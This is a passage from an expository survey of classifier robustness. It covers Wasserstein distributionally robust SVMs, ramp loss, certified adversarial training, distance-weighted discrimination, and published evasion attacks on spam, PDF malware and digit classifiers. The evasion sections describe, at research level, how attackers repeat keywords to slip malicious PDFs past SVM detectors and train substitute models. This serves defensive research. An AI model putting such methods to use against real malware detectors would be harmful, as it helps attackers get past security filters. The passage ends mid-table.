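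The result also requires that labels never change. If changing a label counts as moving the example a finite distance κ, the adversary can use its budget to flip labels. In the example with score margins 3, 0.5 and −1, flipping the label at 3 raises that example's hinge loss from 0 to 4. Moving the input by a distance κ would raise it by at most κ, so flipping does more damage when κ is below 4. At κ = 1 and radius 0.2, the adversary flips the label on 60 percent of that example's weight, and the worst average loss is 1.63 instead of 1.03. Flipping raises the loss most for the examples classified correctly with the most confidence, so training no longer favours very large scores. The problem remains convex, but it no longer reduces to adding an ordinary norm penalty. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider a finite κ more realistic for most applications, since few data sets have perfect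 labels.

A ball that contains the true distribution gives an upper bound on the expected test loss. The radius needed to contain it can shrink very slowly, at a rate of m^(−1/(d+1)) for m examples and d features. With ten features, halving the radius takes 2,048 times as many examples. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues cite later work showing that a radius of order 1/√m is asymptotically the right choice, even though such a ball is too small to contain the true distribution with constant confidence.

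### Counting errors instead of hinge loss

Under the hinge loss, an adversary gains by pushing a misclassified input even farther from the boundary, although the prediction is already wrong. In *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021) instead minimise the worst-case probability of error over the Wasserstein ball. This probability depends on each input's distance to misclassification, which is zero for an input that is already misclassified.

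The adversary does best by moving the correctly classified inputs nearest the boundary first, each just far enough to cause an error. With ‖w‖∗ = 1, the three examples above have distances of 3, 0.5 and 0. Moving the whole example at distance 0.5 uses 0.5/3 ≈ 0.167 of a budget of 0.2. The remaining 0.033 is enough to move a probability mass of 0.011 from the example at distance 3. The worst-case error rate is therefore 67.8 percent, up from 33.3 percent.

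By duality, this worst-case error equals

min over t > 0 of { ρt + average of max(0, 1 − t × distance) }.

For a linear classifier, the distance is max(0, score margin)/‖w‖∗, and one can scale w and b so that ‖w‖∗ = t. The training problem becomes

minimise ρ‖w‖∗ + average of min(1, max(0, 1 − score margin)).

The capped hinge loss in this formula is the ramp loss. It never exceeds 1, however far an example lies on the wrong side. The cap makes the problem non-convex, so a solver may stop at a local minimum.

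For a small enough radius, the solution makes as few training errors as possible and, among such classifiers, stays farthest from the nearest correctly classified point. This generalises the separable SVM, but the radius must be below that distance divided by m, the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples and a distance of 0.1, the limit is 0.00001. At larger radii, the solution maximises the average distance to misclassification over the worst-placed inputs, whose share of the data equals the worst-case error rate. This average is a conditional value-at-risk, a risk measure common in finance.

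Ho-Nguyen and Wright tested a smoothed ramp loss on artificial data. On separable data, the solver reached the same solution from all 20 random starting points once there were 800 to 1,600 training examples in five dimensions, or 6,400 to 12,800 in forty. They also proved that for spherically symmetric data with clean labels, the only stationary point is the global minimum.

The robustness tests used 10,000 training examples in ten dimensions. About 5, 10 or 15 percent of them were relabelled from +1 to −1 and moved deeper into the positive side. On clean test data, the hinge-loss classifier's error rose sharply with the share of bad labels, while the ramp-loss classifier's error stayed much more stable. The worst-placed test inputs were also at least as far from the ramp-loss boundary as from the hinge-loss boundary. Both methods used the same penalty coefficient, which was not tuned separately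 for the hinge loss.

This is good evidence of resistance to mislabelled outliers, as the capped loss would suggest. It is weaker evidence for the distributional theory, because the theory excludes label changes from the shifts it covers, and the experiment consists of label changes.

### A price instead of a budget

The formulas above rely on a linear score. For neural networks, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, dropped the fixed radius and charged the adversary a price γ for each unit of squared distance. The loss at a training input x becomes

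φ(x) = max over x′ of { loss(x′) − γ‖x′ − x‖₂² }.

The adversary now solves a separate problem for each example, although no example has a fixed budget. If the loss near x is roughly linear with slope g, the best x′ lies g/(2γ) from x. At γ = 2, an input with slope 1 moves by 0.25 and one with slope 4 moves by 1, so the adversary moves inputs furthest where the loss rises fastest.

The penalty also makes the search for x′ reliable. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to the input changes by at most L per unit of distance. When γ is larger than L, the penalty term curves downward faster than the loss can curve upward, so the expression in braces has a single peak that gradient ascent will find. This guarantee requires a smooth network. ReLU activations have a kink at zero, and finding the worst perturbation with them is NP-hard in general, so Sinha and colleagues recommend smooth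 activations. Training alternates between a few steps of ascent on x′ and an update of the weights at the point found. It took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other forms of adversarial training.

The certificate takes one line to derive. A distribution within radius ρ, measured in squared distance, incurs total charges of at most γρ. Its expected loss is therefore at most

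γρ + average of φ(x).

This bound holds for every ρ and γ, and for a given γ it is tightest when ρ equals the radius the adversary uses. Extending the bound from the training sample to the underlying distribution adds a statistical error term, which Sinha and colleagues concede may be too large for security-critical use. The term disappears when the bound is applied to a fixed set of test examples.

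They trained a small convolutional network on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. At the chosen γ of about 0.37, the single-peak condition held for 98 percent of the training images. All the methods they compared classified at least 99 percent of clean test images correctly. Under small l2 and l-infinity attacks, their network made fewer errors than networks trained on per-point perturbations. Under large attacks, it did worse. Defending against large attacks requires a low γ, at which the single-peak condition fails and the method becomes a heuristic like the others.

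### Shared budgets for larger networks

Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, object that a fixed γ is exact for some radius but may be far from right for the radius the user wants. They set the radius directly and approximate the worst case for small shifts. They limit the root mean square of the l-infinity changes across all images, so an adversary can change some images more by changing others less. To first order, the adversary should change each image in proportion to the l1 norm of its gradient. Their attack uses a loss that, much like the ramp loss, is flat once an image is misclassified, which leaves more of the allowed change for images that are still classified correctly.

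They took five networks already adversarially trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and trained each for up to 20 more passes through the original images. The table gives percent accuracy before and after this extra training, with a budget of 8/255 of the pixel range.

| Original training | Clean | Per-point budget | Shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only, 100 passes | 84.9 → 83.7 | 57.1 → 60.0 | 43.0 → 50.5 |
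| CIFAR-10 only, 115 passes | 86.5 → 85.4 | 60.1 → 62.1 | 43.8 → 53.4 |
| Extra real images, 400 passes | 89.5 → 85.9 | 66.4 → 63.4 | 51.0 → 52.1 |
| 20 million synthetic images, 200 passes | 92.2 → 88.9 | 70.9 → 68.7 | 53.2 → 58.0 |
| 20 million synthetic images, 2,400 passes | 92.4 → 91.5 | 70.6 → 69.2 | 52.1 → 55.9 |

Before the extra training, letting the adversary share the budget across points lowered accuracy by 14 to 18 points compared with a per-point budget of the same size. The extra training recovered 1 to 10 points under the shared budget but lowered clean accuracy. For the three networks trained on additional data, it also lowered accuracy under the per-point budget. Bai and colleagues evaluated the networks with the same kind of 20-step attack they used in training, so a different attack might find more errors.

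A shared budget is also awkward to compute, because the right change to one image depends on all the others. Bai and colleagues re-estimate the average gradient size from a tenth of the training set at every update. They say this would not be feasible with the huge synthetic sets.

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) collects candidate perturbations of each test input from existing attacks, then divides the input's probability among them to make the expected loss as large as the radius allows. This gives a lower bound on the true worst case, whereas the certificate of Sinha and colleagues is an upper bound.

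For SVMs, *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) addresses both corrupted training data and a later shift in the distribution. One step of its analysis limits the length of the weight vector w to 1/(λσ), where σ bounds the root-mean-square size of the clean data in every direction. Excluding larger weights raises the expected hinge loss only slightly, by at most an amount of order λ.

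### Does an average budget protect any single input?

Suppose a classifier gets every input right and every input lies at distance 1 from the boundary. An adversary with a per-point budget of 0.01 can't change any predicted label, but one that can shift the distribution within a Wasserstein ball of radius 0.01 can push 1 percent of the inputs across the boundary. The error rate is guaranteed not to exceed 1 percent, but the inputs in that 1 percent have no protection. A limit on average movement therefore suits gradual drift better than it suits medical diagnosis or stop sign recognition in self-driving cars.

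At equal radius, an adversary with an average budget is stronger than one with a per-point budget. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, proved that a per-point budget of ε gives the same worst-case expected loss as a ball of radius ε in the infinity-Wasserstein distance, which measures the longest move instead of the average one. Every distribution in that ball also lies in the ordinary Wasserstein ball of the same radius, so training against the ordinary ball minimises an upper bound on the average loss under per-point attacks. In the example with score margins 3, 0.5 and −1, a per-point budget of 0.6 gives an average loss of 1.23, and the ordinary Wasserstein ball of radius 0.6 gives 1.43.

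This addresses the objection that average budgets are weak, but it still concerns an average loss. Per-point adversarial training also uses one, and it too can do worse on some examples to do better on others.

Intermediate budgets can limit how far any one example moves. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, study Wasserstein distances that average the p-th power of the distance moved. For squared-error regression with p of at least 2, they proved that the worst case is the same as giving example i its own budget tᵢ, subject to

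average of tᵢᵖ ≤ ρᵖ.

No tᵢ can exceed m^(1/p)ρ. With 10,000 examples and ρ = 0.01, this limit is 1 at p = 2, 0.1 at p = 4 and 0.01 at p = ∞, which is the per-point budget. Below p = 2 the worst-case loss is infinite, because moving a tiny fraction of the distribution far away increases the squared loss faster than it uses up the budget. Stefansson and colleagues also proved that for every p from 2 to infinity, one can set the radius without knowing the noise level and still get an error that shrinks as 1/√m. Their results are for regression, and they do not test classifiers.

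The penalty-based method of Sinha and colleagues can also provide a guarantee for a single input. By the definition of φ, the loss at any x′ is at most φ(x) + γ‖x′ − x‖₂². With cross-entropy loss, a value below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 means that the network gives the correct class a probability above one half. At γ = 0.37, the network therefore still classifies a digit image with φ(x) below 0.32 correctly after any change of l2 length up to 1. The guarantee depends on computing φ(x) accurately, so it requires the single-peak condition to hold for that image.

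## What does weighting points by distance from the boundary do?

Most of the classifiers described so far evaluate the hinge loss on changed inputs, but distance-weighted discrimination (DWD) changes the loss itself. Only the support vectors determine an SVM's boundary, whereas every training point has some influence in DWD, and the points nearest the boundary have the most. Marron and Todd (2002), in *Distance Weighted Discrimination*, proposed the method for data with few examples and many features, such as the activity of thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. They designed it to classify new data from the same source, not to resist attackers.

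### Data piling

Suppose there are n training points with d features each, and we look for a w and b that give every point a score equal to its label. This means solving n equations in d + 1 unknowns. If d is at least n − 1, a solution exists unless the points lie in some special arrangement. When the points are projected onto this w, each class lands on a single value, different from that of the other class. Marron and Todd named this data piling.

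The equations for data piling would have a solution even if the labels had been assigned by coin toss. The direction that appears to separate the classes perfectly therefore reflects chance features of the training set, and new points from the same classes will not pile up along it. Marron, Todd and Ahn, who published the full account of DWD in 2007, therefore took data piling as a sign of overfitting.

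An SVM usually piles up some of the points at a score margin of 1. *Flexible High-Dimensional Classification Machines and Their Asymptotic Properties* (Qiao and Zhang, 2015) attributes this to the shape of the hinge loss, which is zero once a point's score margin reaches 1. Training has no reason to raise the margin further, so many points stop there. In a simulation from *Another Look at DWD* (Wang and Zou, 2015) with 200 features and 50 points per class, 65 of the 100 points became support vectors. With so many support vectors, the error bound that Cortes and Vapnik cite is useless.

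Marron, Todd and Ahn measured the effect on simulated data with 20 points per class in 39 dimensions, the fewest in which 40 points can pile up completely. Every coordinate has Gaussian noise of variance 1. The class means differ only in the first coordinate, where they are 2.2 and −2.2, so the best w points along that coordinate. Marron and Todd found that the direction of complete piling is nearly perpendicular to the best w, so it is of little use for classifying new points. The table gives the angle θ between the best w and the w that the SVM and DWD each find. It also gives the error on new points, which is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below −2.2 cos θ if the boundary passes midway between the class means.

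| Direction | Angle to the best direction | Implied error on new points |
|---|---|---|
| SVM | 35.8° | 3.7% |
| DWD | 25.4° | 2.3% |
| Best possible | 0° | 1.4% |

DWD's direction also varies less than the SVM's from one training set to the next. Qiao and Zhang drew ten data sets from the same source, with 12 features and 120 points per class, and scaled each method's w to length 1. The variance of w, summed over its coordinates, was 0.045 for the SVM and 0.003 for DWD. When they moved one support vector slightly in a two-dimensional example, the SVM's boundary visibly shifted while DWD's hardly moved. Both results concern changes in the training data, so they are more relevant to poisoning than to attacks at test time.

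### From inverse distances to a loss

DWD solves

minimise Σᵢ (1/rᵢ + Cξᵢ) subject to rᵢ = yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) + ξᵢ ≥ 0, ξᵢ ≥ 0 and ‖w‖₂ = 1.

Since w has length 1, yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) is the Euclidean distance from xᵢ to the boundary, negative if the point is on the wrong side. The slack ξᵢ makes up for distances that are negative or too small, with a penalty of C per unit.

The dual problem shows why every point counts. It assigns each training point a weight αᵢ, and w points along Σᵢαᵢyᵢxᵢ. The SVM has a dual of the same kind:

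SVM: maximise Σᵢ αᵢ − ½‖Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ‖₂²

DWD: maximise 2 Σᵢ √αᵢ − ‖Σᵢ αᵢyᵢxᵢ‖₂

In both problems, each αᵢ must lie between 0 and C, and the weights of the two classes must have the same sum. The term that rewards larger weights in the SVM's objective is linear in αᵢ, so many of the weights can be zero at the maximum. The DWD objective uses a square root instead, which has infinite slope at zero, so a small positive weight is always better than none. At the solution, αᵢ = 1/rᵢ², so a point twice as far from the boundary has a quarter of the influence. The slack keeps αᵢ from exceeding C.

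Marron and Todd compare these weights to forces that push on the boundary from either side until it comes to rest. Their example has one positive point at (3, 0) and four negative points at (−3, 3), (−3, 1), (−3, −1) and (−3, −3). The SVM puts the boundary halfway, where the first coordinate is 0, and DWD puts it where the first coordinate is 1. With the DWD boundary, the positive point is at distance 2 and has influence 1/4. The four negative points are at distance 4 and have influence 1/16 each, which also adds up to 1/4.

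The slack variables can be eliminated to show what DWD charges each point. For a point at signed distance v, the cheapest slack is just enough to bring r up to 1/√C, or none if v is already larger. The charge is then 1/v beyond that distance and a straight line, 2√C − Cv, below it. Wang and Zou (2017), in *Another look at distance-weighted discrimination*, rescale w and b to turn this into a loss plus a penalty. They do so for a generalised DWD that replaces 1/r with 1/r^q for any positive q:

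minimise the average of V_q(yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b)) + λ‖w‖₂²,

where V_q(u) = 1 − u if u ≤ q/(q + 1), and V_q(u) = q^q / ((q + 1)^(q+1) u^q) if u is larger.

For standard DWD, q = 1, and the loss is 1 − u for score margins u up to ½ and 1/(4u) beyond that. The straight part is the same as in the hinge loss, but the tail keeps falling without reaching zero, so moving a point farther from the boundary always lowers the loss.

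As q grows, the loss approaches the hinge loss. The two differ most at a score margin of 1, where the gap is 0.25 for q = 1 and 0.035 for q = 10. The influence of distant points shrinks much faster than this gap. At a score margin of 2, the loss falls by 0.06 per unit of margin for q = 1 but by only 0.0002 for q = 10. A classifier with q = 10 therefore treats points far from the boundary almost as an SVM does.

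The tail also makes it possible to convert a score into a probability, which an SVM's scores don't allow. When q = 1 and an input's probability p of being positive is above one half, the best score with unlimited data and a flexible enough model is ½√(p/(1 − p)). A score of 1.5 then corresponds to a probability of 0.9. Under the hinge loss, the best score is 1 for every such input. Wang and Zou also proved that DWD with a Gaussian kernel is consistent, which the 2007 paper had left open.

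Slow computation long limited the use of DWD. Marron and Todd solved it as a second-order cone programme, which takes longer than the SVM's quadratic programme. Wang and Zou's algorithm instead replaces the loss at each step with a quadratic curve that touches it at the current solution and lies above it everywhere else, then minimises that curve exactly. With 500 examples and 50 features, this took about 0.01 seconds, compared with about 1 second for the older MATLAB program. The method does not carry over to the hinge loss, because it requires a loss without a kink and the quadratic curve gets steeper as q grows.

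### How accurate is it?

DWD did not always perform best in the original tests on four kinds of simulated data. One kind was the pair of spherical Gaussian classes from the piling experiment. There the best direction is the difference between the class means, so the simple method of using the line between the two sample means is hard to beat.

The second simulation keeps 80 percent of those points and replaces the rest with outliers centred at (100, 500, 0, …) for the positive class and at the opposite position for the negative class. These outliers are easy to classify, but they shift the class means. Even with unlimited data, the difference between the means would point 78° away from the first coordinate, and a boundary perpendicular to it would misclassify 32 percent of the ordinary points. The third simulation instead moves each outlier by 100 along a randomly chosen coordinate, and the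 outlier's first coordinate carries almost no information about its class. The last simulation draws both classes around the same centre, one much more spread out than the other, and adds the square of each coordinate as an extra feature so that a linear boundary can separate them.

Marron and Todd conclude that every method is best in some setting, and that where the SVM or the mean difference is best, DWD performs nearly as well. They report similar overall performance on gene-expression data.

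Wang and Zou's simulations test the tail more cleanly, because the same software ran both standard DWD (q = 1) and DWD with q = 100,000, which is practically the hinge loss. With 300 features, 500 training examples and a linear classifier, the error was 22.0 percent at q = 1 and 28.5 percent at q = 100,000. A separate SVM program had an error of 27.4 percent, and the lowest possible error was 18.9 percent. The inverse-distance tail therefore cut the error by about 6 points here. With a Gaussian kernel it made no difference, and the error was 22.1 percent at both values of q.

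The advantage does not extend to ordinary data sets. Wang and Zou also compared the methods on 16 public benchmarks, averaging over 50 random splits of each. The SVM had a lower error than standard DWD on 12 of the 16 with linear classifiers and on 14 with Gaussian kernels. Only one benchmark has more features than examples, a set of 126 voice recordings with 309 features. Linear DWD had a lower error there than the linear SVM, 16.3 percent against 17.4, but the standard errors are about 0.9, so the difference could be due to chance.

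Wang and Zou's summary is more favourable to DWD because it refers to a version with q chosen by cross-validation. With Gaussian kernels, that version beat the SVM on 10 of the 16 sets. But one of the four candidate values of q was again 100,000, which makes DWD almost an SVM, so cross-validation could select that value whenever it worked better. These results support tuning the shape of the loss, but they don't show that distant points should generally influence the boundary.

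### Unbalanced classes

In the example with one positive and four negative points, DWD moves the boundary towards the positive point. Marron and Todd call this position "more appropriately weighted" than the SVM's. Later researchers treat the same shift as a defect.

DWD requires the two classes to have equal total influence on the boundary. If one class has four times as many points as the other, each of its points must have about a quarter of the influence, which puts them about twice as far from the boundary. As the imbalance grows, the boundary therefore moves towards the smaller class. Qiao and Zhang proved that in the limit DWD ignores that class entirely. The SVM is much less affected, since adding points far from the boundary does not change its solution.

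Neither the SVM nor distance-weighted discrimination (DWD) works well when the data are both unbalanced and high-dimensional. In *Distance-weighted Support Vector Machine*, Qiao and Zhang (2015) simulated 200 positive and 50 negative points with 300 features. The SVM's direction showed severe data piling and was 67° from the best one. DWD's projections kept the bell shape of the true classes, but its boundary was too close to the smaller class. Their method uses two parallel boundaries. The DWD loss on one mainly determines the direction, and the hinge loss on the other sets the offset that the classifier uses.

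A simpler fix is to weight the classes. *Weighted distance weighted discrimination and its asymptotic properties* (Qiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2010) multiplies each point's entire loss, 1/r + Cξ, by a weight that depends only on the point's class. In the small example, a weight of 1/4 for the negative points moves the boundary back to 0, where the SVM puts it. The weights can also account for errors that differ in seriousness, such as missing a tumour and raising a false alarm, or for a training sample that over-represents one class.

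Collecting more data to equalise the class sizes may not help. Marron and Todd note that adding three positive points near (100, 0) would leave the DWD boundary almost unchanged, because points that far away have hardly any influence. The classes would then be the same size, so weights based on class size would be equal and would not move the boundary either.

### Does distance weighting protect against the worst case?

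The DWD papers do not ask this, so the two calculations that follow are new here, not results from that literature.

Suppose the data are separable, w has length 1, and an attacker can move every point by up to ε in the l2 norm. The worst perturbation reduces every distance from r to r − ε. Training against this perturbation minimises Σᵢ 1/(rᵢ − ε), with every rᵢ larger than ε. A point's influence then becomes 1/(r − ε)². With ε = 0.25 and the boundary held fixed, the influences change as follows.

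| Distance r | Influence without attack | Influence under attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.78 | 1.78 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.31 |

All three influences rise, but the nearest point's share of the total goes from 76 to 88 percent. Worst-case training thus concentrates influence on the points closest to the boundary, whereas DWD was meant to spread it out. As ε approaches the largest distance that any boundary can keep from all the training points, the boundaries that stay at least ε from every point narrow to the separable SVM's. Robust DWD therefore turns into an SVM as ε grows, and in high dimensions the piling would return.

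Ordinary DWD also protects the training points less than the SVM does. In the example with five points, the SVM keeps all of them at distance 3 from the boundary, while DWD leaves the positive point at distance 2. An l2 change of 2.5 could flip that point's predicted label under DWD but could not flip any under the SVM.

The other calculation limits the sizes of all the perturbations to a total budget c. The loss V_q never rises by more than the score margin falls, so the total loss can rise by at most c‖w‖∗, by the same argument as for the hinge loss. The adversary can reach this bound when at least one point has a score margin of q/(q + 1) or less, by using the whole budget on that point, where the loss is a straight line of slope −1. If every score margin is larger, the largest possible increase is strictly less than c‖w‖∗.

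When q = 1, ‖w‖∗ = 1 and c = 0.6, score margins of 3, 0.5 and −1 give a total DWD loss of 2.58 and a worst case of 3.18, exactly 0.6 more. For margins of 3, 2 and 2.5, the adversary does the most damage by lowering the 2 to 1.4. This adds only 0.05 to the loss, although the penalty is still 0.6.

On non-separable data, then, DWD with a norm penalty has the same exact equivalence as the SVM. On separable data, the equivalence may not be exact for DWD, even after training. A trained SVM always has at least one point with a score margin of 1 or less, where the bound is exact. In DWD, however, shrinking w raises the loss of every correctly classified point, so with a small penalty all the score margins can end up above ½. This is likely for the data DWD was designed for, which are nearly always separable.

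The guarantee comes from the norm penalty and the limit on the loss's slope, not from the inverse distances. Any loss whose slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value, such as the logistic loss, has the same upper bound. The bound is exact for DWD because of the part of its loss that matches the hinge loss.

### Minimum, average or inverse distance?

On separable data, the SVM maximises the smallest distance from the training points to the boundary. Qiao and Zhang point out that DWD maximises the harmonic mean of the distances, which is the number of points divided by the sum of their inverse distances. Fawzi and colleagues measure robustness by the ordinary average distance and contrast this with the SVM's minimum. The harmonic mean always lies between the minimum and the average, and is much more sensitive than the average to a single short distance.

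The three measures can disagree about which classifier is best. Suppose three classifiers all label the same three points correctly, at the distances shown.

| Distances | Minimum | Harmonic mean | Average | Correct after an attack of 0.55 | Correct after an attack of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 0.5, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.86 | 1.17 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
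| 0.1, 2, 4 | 0.1 | 0.28 | 2.03 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

The minimum distance is best in the top row, the harmonic mean in the middle row and the average in the bottom row. The middle row is not the most accurate under either attack. Robust accuracy depends on how many distances exceed the attacker's budget, so a single summary of the distances cannot replace it.

Outliers can also give a poor classifier a large average distance. Fawzi and colleagues proved that if a linear classifier makes no errors on two equally common classes, its average distance is at most half the distance between the class means. The bound holds because averaging over both classes cancels the offset b, leaving half the difference between the means projected onto w. The average is therefore largest when w points along that difference, which outliers can distort badly. In the simulation with outliers around (100, 500),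 the mean-difference direction has an average distance of over 100, compared with about 22 for the first coordinate, but it misclassifies almost a third of the ordinary points. Under Fawzi and colleagues' measure, a wrongly classified point also counts as robust if it lies far from the boundary, because the measure is the change needed to alter the predicted label, whether or not that label is right.

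All these figures describe points whose distances are already known, but a classifier has to resist attacks on new points. On new points, DWD's better direction can matter more than its shorter minimum distance. In the 39-dimensional experiment, an l2 attack of size 1 on new points would raise the error to 22 percent for the SVM's direction, 16 percent for DWD's and 12 percent for the best direction. These percentages again assume a boundary midway between the means. DWD does better than the SVM because it overfits the 40 training points less. In that problem the most accurate direction is also the most robust one in the l2 norm, so moving w closer to it helps against both noise and attack.

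## How have SVMs held up under attack?

In most tests so far, experimenters deleted features at random or moved inputs without using the trained weights. Attacks that use the weights easily make linear SVMs misclassify inputs. Kernel SVMs have held up better, but partly because the attacks failed to find changes that would have caused errors.

### Following the slope of the score

Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, start from a malicious input and search for the input with the lowest score within a fixed distance of it. The search repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest. If a step goes beyond the allowed distance, the search returns to the edge of the region. The attack pushes the score as low as it can, even though barely crossing the boundary would flip the label, because a defender could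 catch inputs just past the boundary by shifting the threshold a little.

A linear SVM has the same slope, w, everywhere, so the search moves directly toward the worst case. With a kernel, the slope varies from point to point, and the search can get stuck at an input that the classifier still detects.

A first demonstration used a linear SVM trained on 100 images of handwritten 3s and 7s. The attacker knew the classifier exactly and could change an image of a 3 by 5,000 grey levels in total, about as much as turning 20 pixels from black to white. The SVM reliably classified the altered 3 as a 7, although it looked only slightly like one.

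The main test was on malicious PDF files. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords appeared in a file. The attacker could only raise these counts, because adding an object to a PDF is easy but removing one can break the file. Biggio and colleagues trained on 500 files, tested on another 500, and set each detector's threshold so that 0.5 percent of legitimate files caused a false alarm. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to get a malicious file past the linear SVM, whatever the strength of its penalty. The attack repeated the keyword whose weight did most to make the file look legitimate. The detection rate of SVMs with a Gaussian kernel fell more slowly as keywords were added.

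Hiding the weights gave little protection. An attacker who knew only the features and the type of classifier could collect 100 files, label them by querying the detector, and train a substitute. Attacks computed on the substitute fooled the real detector almost as often as attacks computed on the detector itself. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) also reports reliable evasion of kernel SVMs with this method.

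Small neural networks at first seemed much more robust than the SVMs because their scores were nearly flat far from the boundary, so the attack's search had no slope to follow and stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones. Many more attacks on the networks succeeded, as did more attacks on one of the Gaussian SVMs, which showed that the original figures had reflected a weakness of the attack.

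### Matching the penalty to the attack

Repeating one keyword works as an attack because a linear SVM can put a large weight on that word. The link between penalties and uncertainty sets suggests penalising w in the norm dual to the one that limits the attacker. If the attacker makes large changes to a few features, this is an l-infinity penalty, which evens out the weights. If the attacker makes small changes to all the features, it is an l1 penalty, which sets many weights to zero.

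Suppose one classifier has 100 weights of 0.1 and another has ten weights of 1 and 90 of zero. The absolute weights add up to 10 in both, so changing every feature by 0.1 lowers either score by at most 1. An attacker with an l1 budget of 10 can lower the first score by at most 1 but the second by as much as 10.

Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017), in *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, tested this rule on SVMs with different penalties. Evenly spread weights have a practical cost, since a classifier with many zero weights needs less memory and time, which matters on phones and embedded devices. They therefore proposed a compromise, the octagonal penalty:

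(1 − ρ)‖w‖₁ + ρ‖w‖∞, with ρ between 0 and 1.

Increasing ρ makes the weights more even, while decreasing it sets more of them to zero. If the penalty has coefficient c, it corresponds to a perturbation that can change every feature by up to (1 − ρ)c and then add further changes totalling up to ρc, because the worst-case effects of these two changes add up.

In each task, the classifier was trained on 500 examples. An attacker with full knowledge of the classifier then altered the malicious half of another 500. The spam filter used 200 words, which the attacker could add or remove. The PDF detector used 114 keyword counts, which the attacker could only raise. In the digit task, the attacker tried to make the classifier read a 9 as an 8.

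| Task | Attack | Penalties that held up best |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | A few words changed | l-infinity |
| PDF malware | A few keywords added many times | l-infinity |
| Digits | Large changes to a few pixels (l1) | l-infinity and octagonal |
| Digits | Small changes to many pixels (l2) | l2 and elastic net (l1 plus squared l2) |

On spam and PDF files, the octagonal penalty produced much sparser weights but was somewhat less secure. These results support half of the rule, but the experiments did not test whether an l1 penalty is best against l-infinity attacks. The attacks on many pixels had an l2 budget, for which the matching penalty is that of the ordinary SVM. The digit results are also only an illustration, because they compare the scores of one altered image under five classifiers, and the size of a score depends on how each classifier scales its weights.

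Demontis and colleagues also measured how evenly a classifier spreads its weight across features, as ‖w‖₁ divided by d‖w‖∞, where d is the number of features. The ratio is 1 when all the weights have the same size and 1/d when only one is nonzero. On the PDF data, the octagonal SVM had less evenly spread weights than the ordinary SVM but was harder to evade. An attacker who can only add keywords can use only those whose weights lower the classifier's score, whereas the ratio counts every weight.

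Russu, Demontis and colleagues (2016), in *Secure Kernel Machines against Evasion Attacks*, applied the same approach to kernels, aiming for security without extra computation. On spam and PDF malware, they found that the choice of kernel is crucial, and that adjusting its parameters and weighting the two kinds of error differently can improve security further. These adjustments make the boundary enclose the legitimate examples more tightly, so an attacker has to imitate those examples instead of moving into an empty region that the classifier labels legitimate. Figures in Russu's doctoral thesis, *Secure Machine Learning against Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2017), show this for Gaussian kernels. Biggio and colleagues had earlier suggested enclosing legitimate examples this way, but warned that it would probably cause more false alarms.

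### Narrow kernels and failed attacks

*Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks* (Han and Rubinstein, 2017) found that a narrower Gaussian kernel can stop the gradient-descent attack almost entirely. The study trained SVMs to tell handwritten 3s from 4s and gave the attack 30 steps to turn each 3 into a 4. The attack always succeeded at a kernel width α of about 7, but it succeeded only 15 percent of the time at a width of 2 and 5 percent at a width of 1. Accuracy on unaltered digits stayed between 99.5 and 99.8 percent. Every attack on linear SVMs succeeded.

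With a narrow kernel, each training image affects the scores only of images close to it, so the score is nearly flat between the two classes. The attack moves an image away from others of its own class but not necessarily towards the other class, so it can get stuck in the gap. With ten digits, each step may also lower the scores of the correct digit and the runner-up together, leaving their order unchanged.

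Han and Rubinstein therefore followed the slope of the ratio between the two highest scores. At a width of 1, this raised the success rate on ten digits from about 24 percent to 100 percent. The average l1 change was about 18, roughly the same as in the old attack's few successes. On a second set of digits, the rate rose only from 38 to 71 percent, because using the ratio works poorly when the competing class's score is negative.

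The narrow kernel had therefore made the boundary harder to find on the first set of digits, but had not moved it out of reach. The ratio method does not work with two classes, so it cannot show whether the robustness seen for 3s and 4s was real.

### Kernel machines and neural networks

*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, by researchers at IIT Bombay, is a much broader comparison. They concentrated on three sets of small greyscale images, each with ten classes: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and QMNIST (digits). They also ran smaller tests on colour photographs, house numbers and three tabular datasets.

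The kernel machines included SVMs, kernel ridge regression and kernel logistic regression, which replaces the hinge loss with the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−score margin)), which keeps falling as the score margin grows. The main kernels were the Gaussian, which depends on the squared distance between two inputs, and the Laplacian, which depends on the distance itself and has a sharp peak where the inputs coincide. The neural networks were fully connected networks, the small convolutional network LeNet, and the much larger WideResNet.

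The main attack, projected gradient descent, took up to 100 steps along the slope of the loss, returning to the allowed region whenever a step left it. A second attack did the same but adjusted its steps automatically. The table gives robust accuracy, the percentage of test images still classified correctly, under projected gradient descent with l-infinity budgets. None of these models had adversarial training.

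| Model | Fashion, clean | Fashion, 8/255 | KMNIST, clean | KMNIST, 8/255 | KMNIST, 20/255 | KMNIST, 40/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 90.5 | 26.9 | 95.5 | 87.3 | 57.6 | 4.1 |
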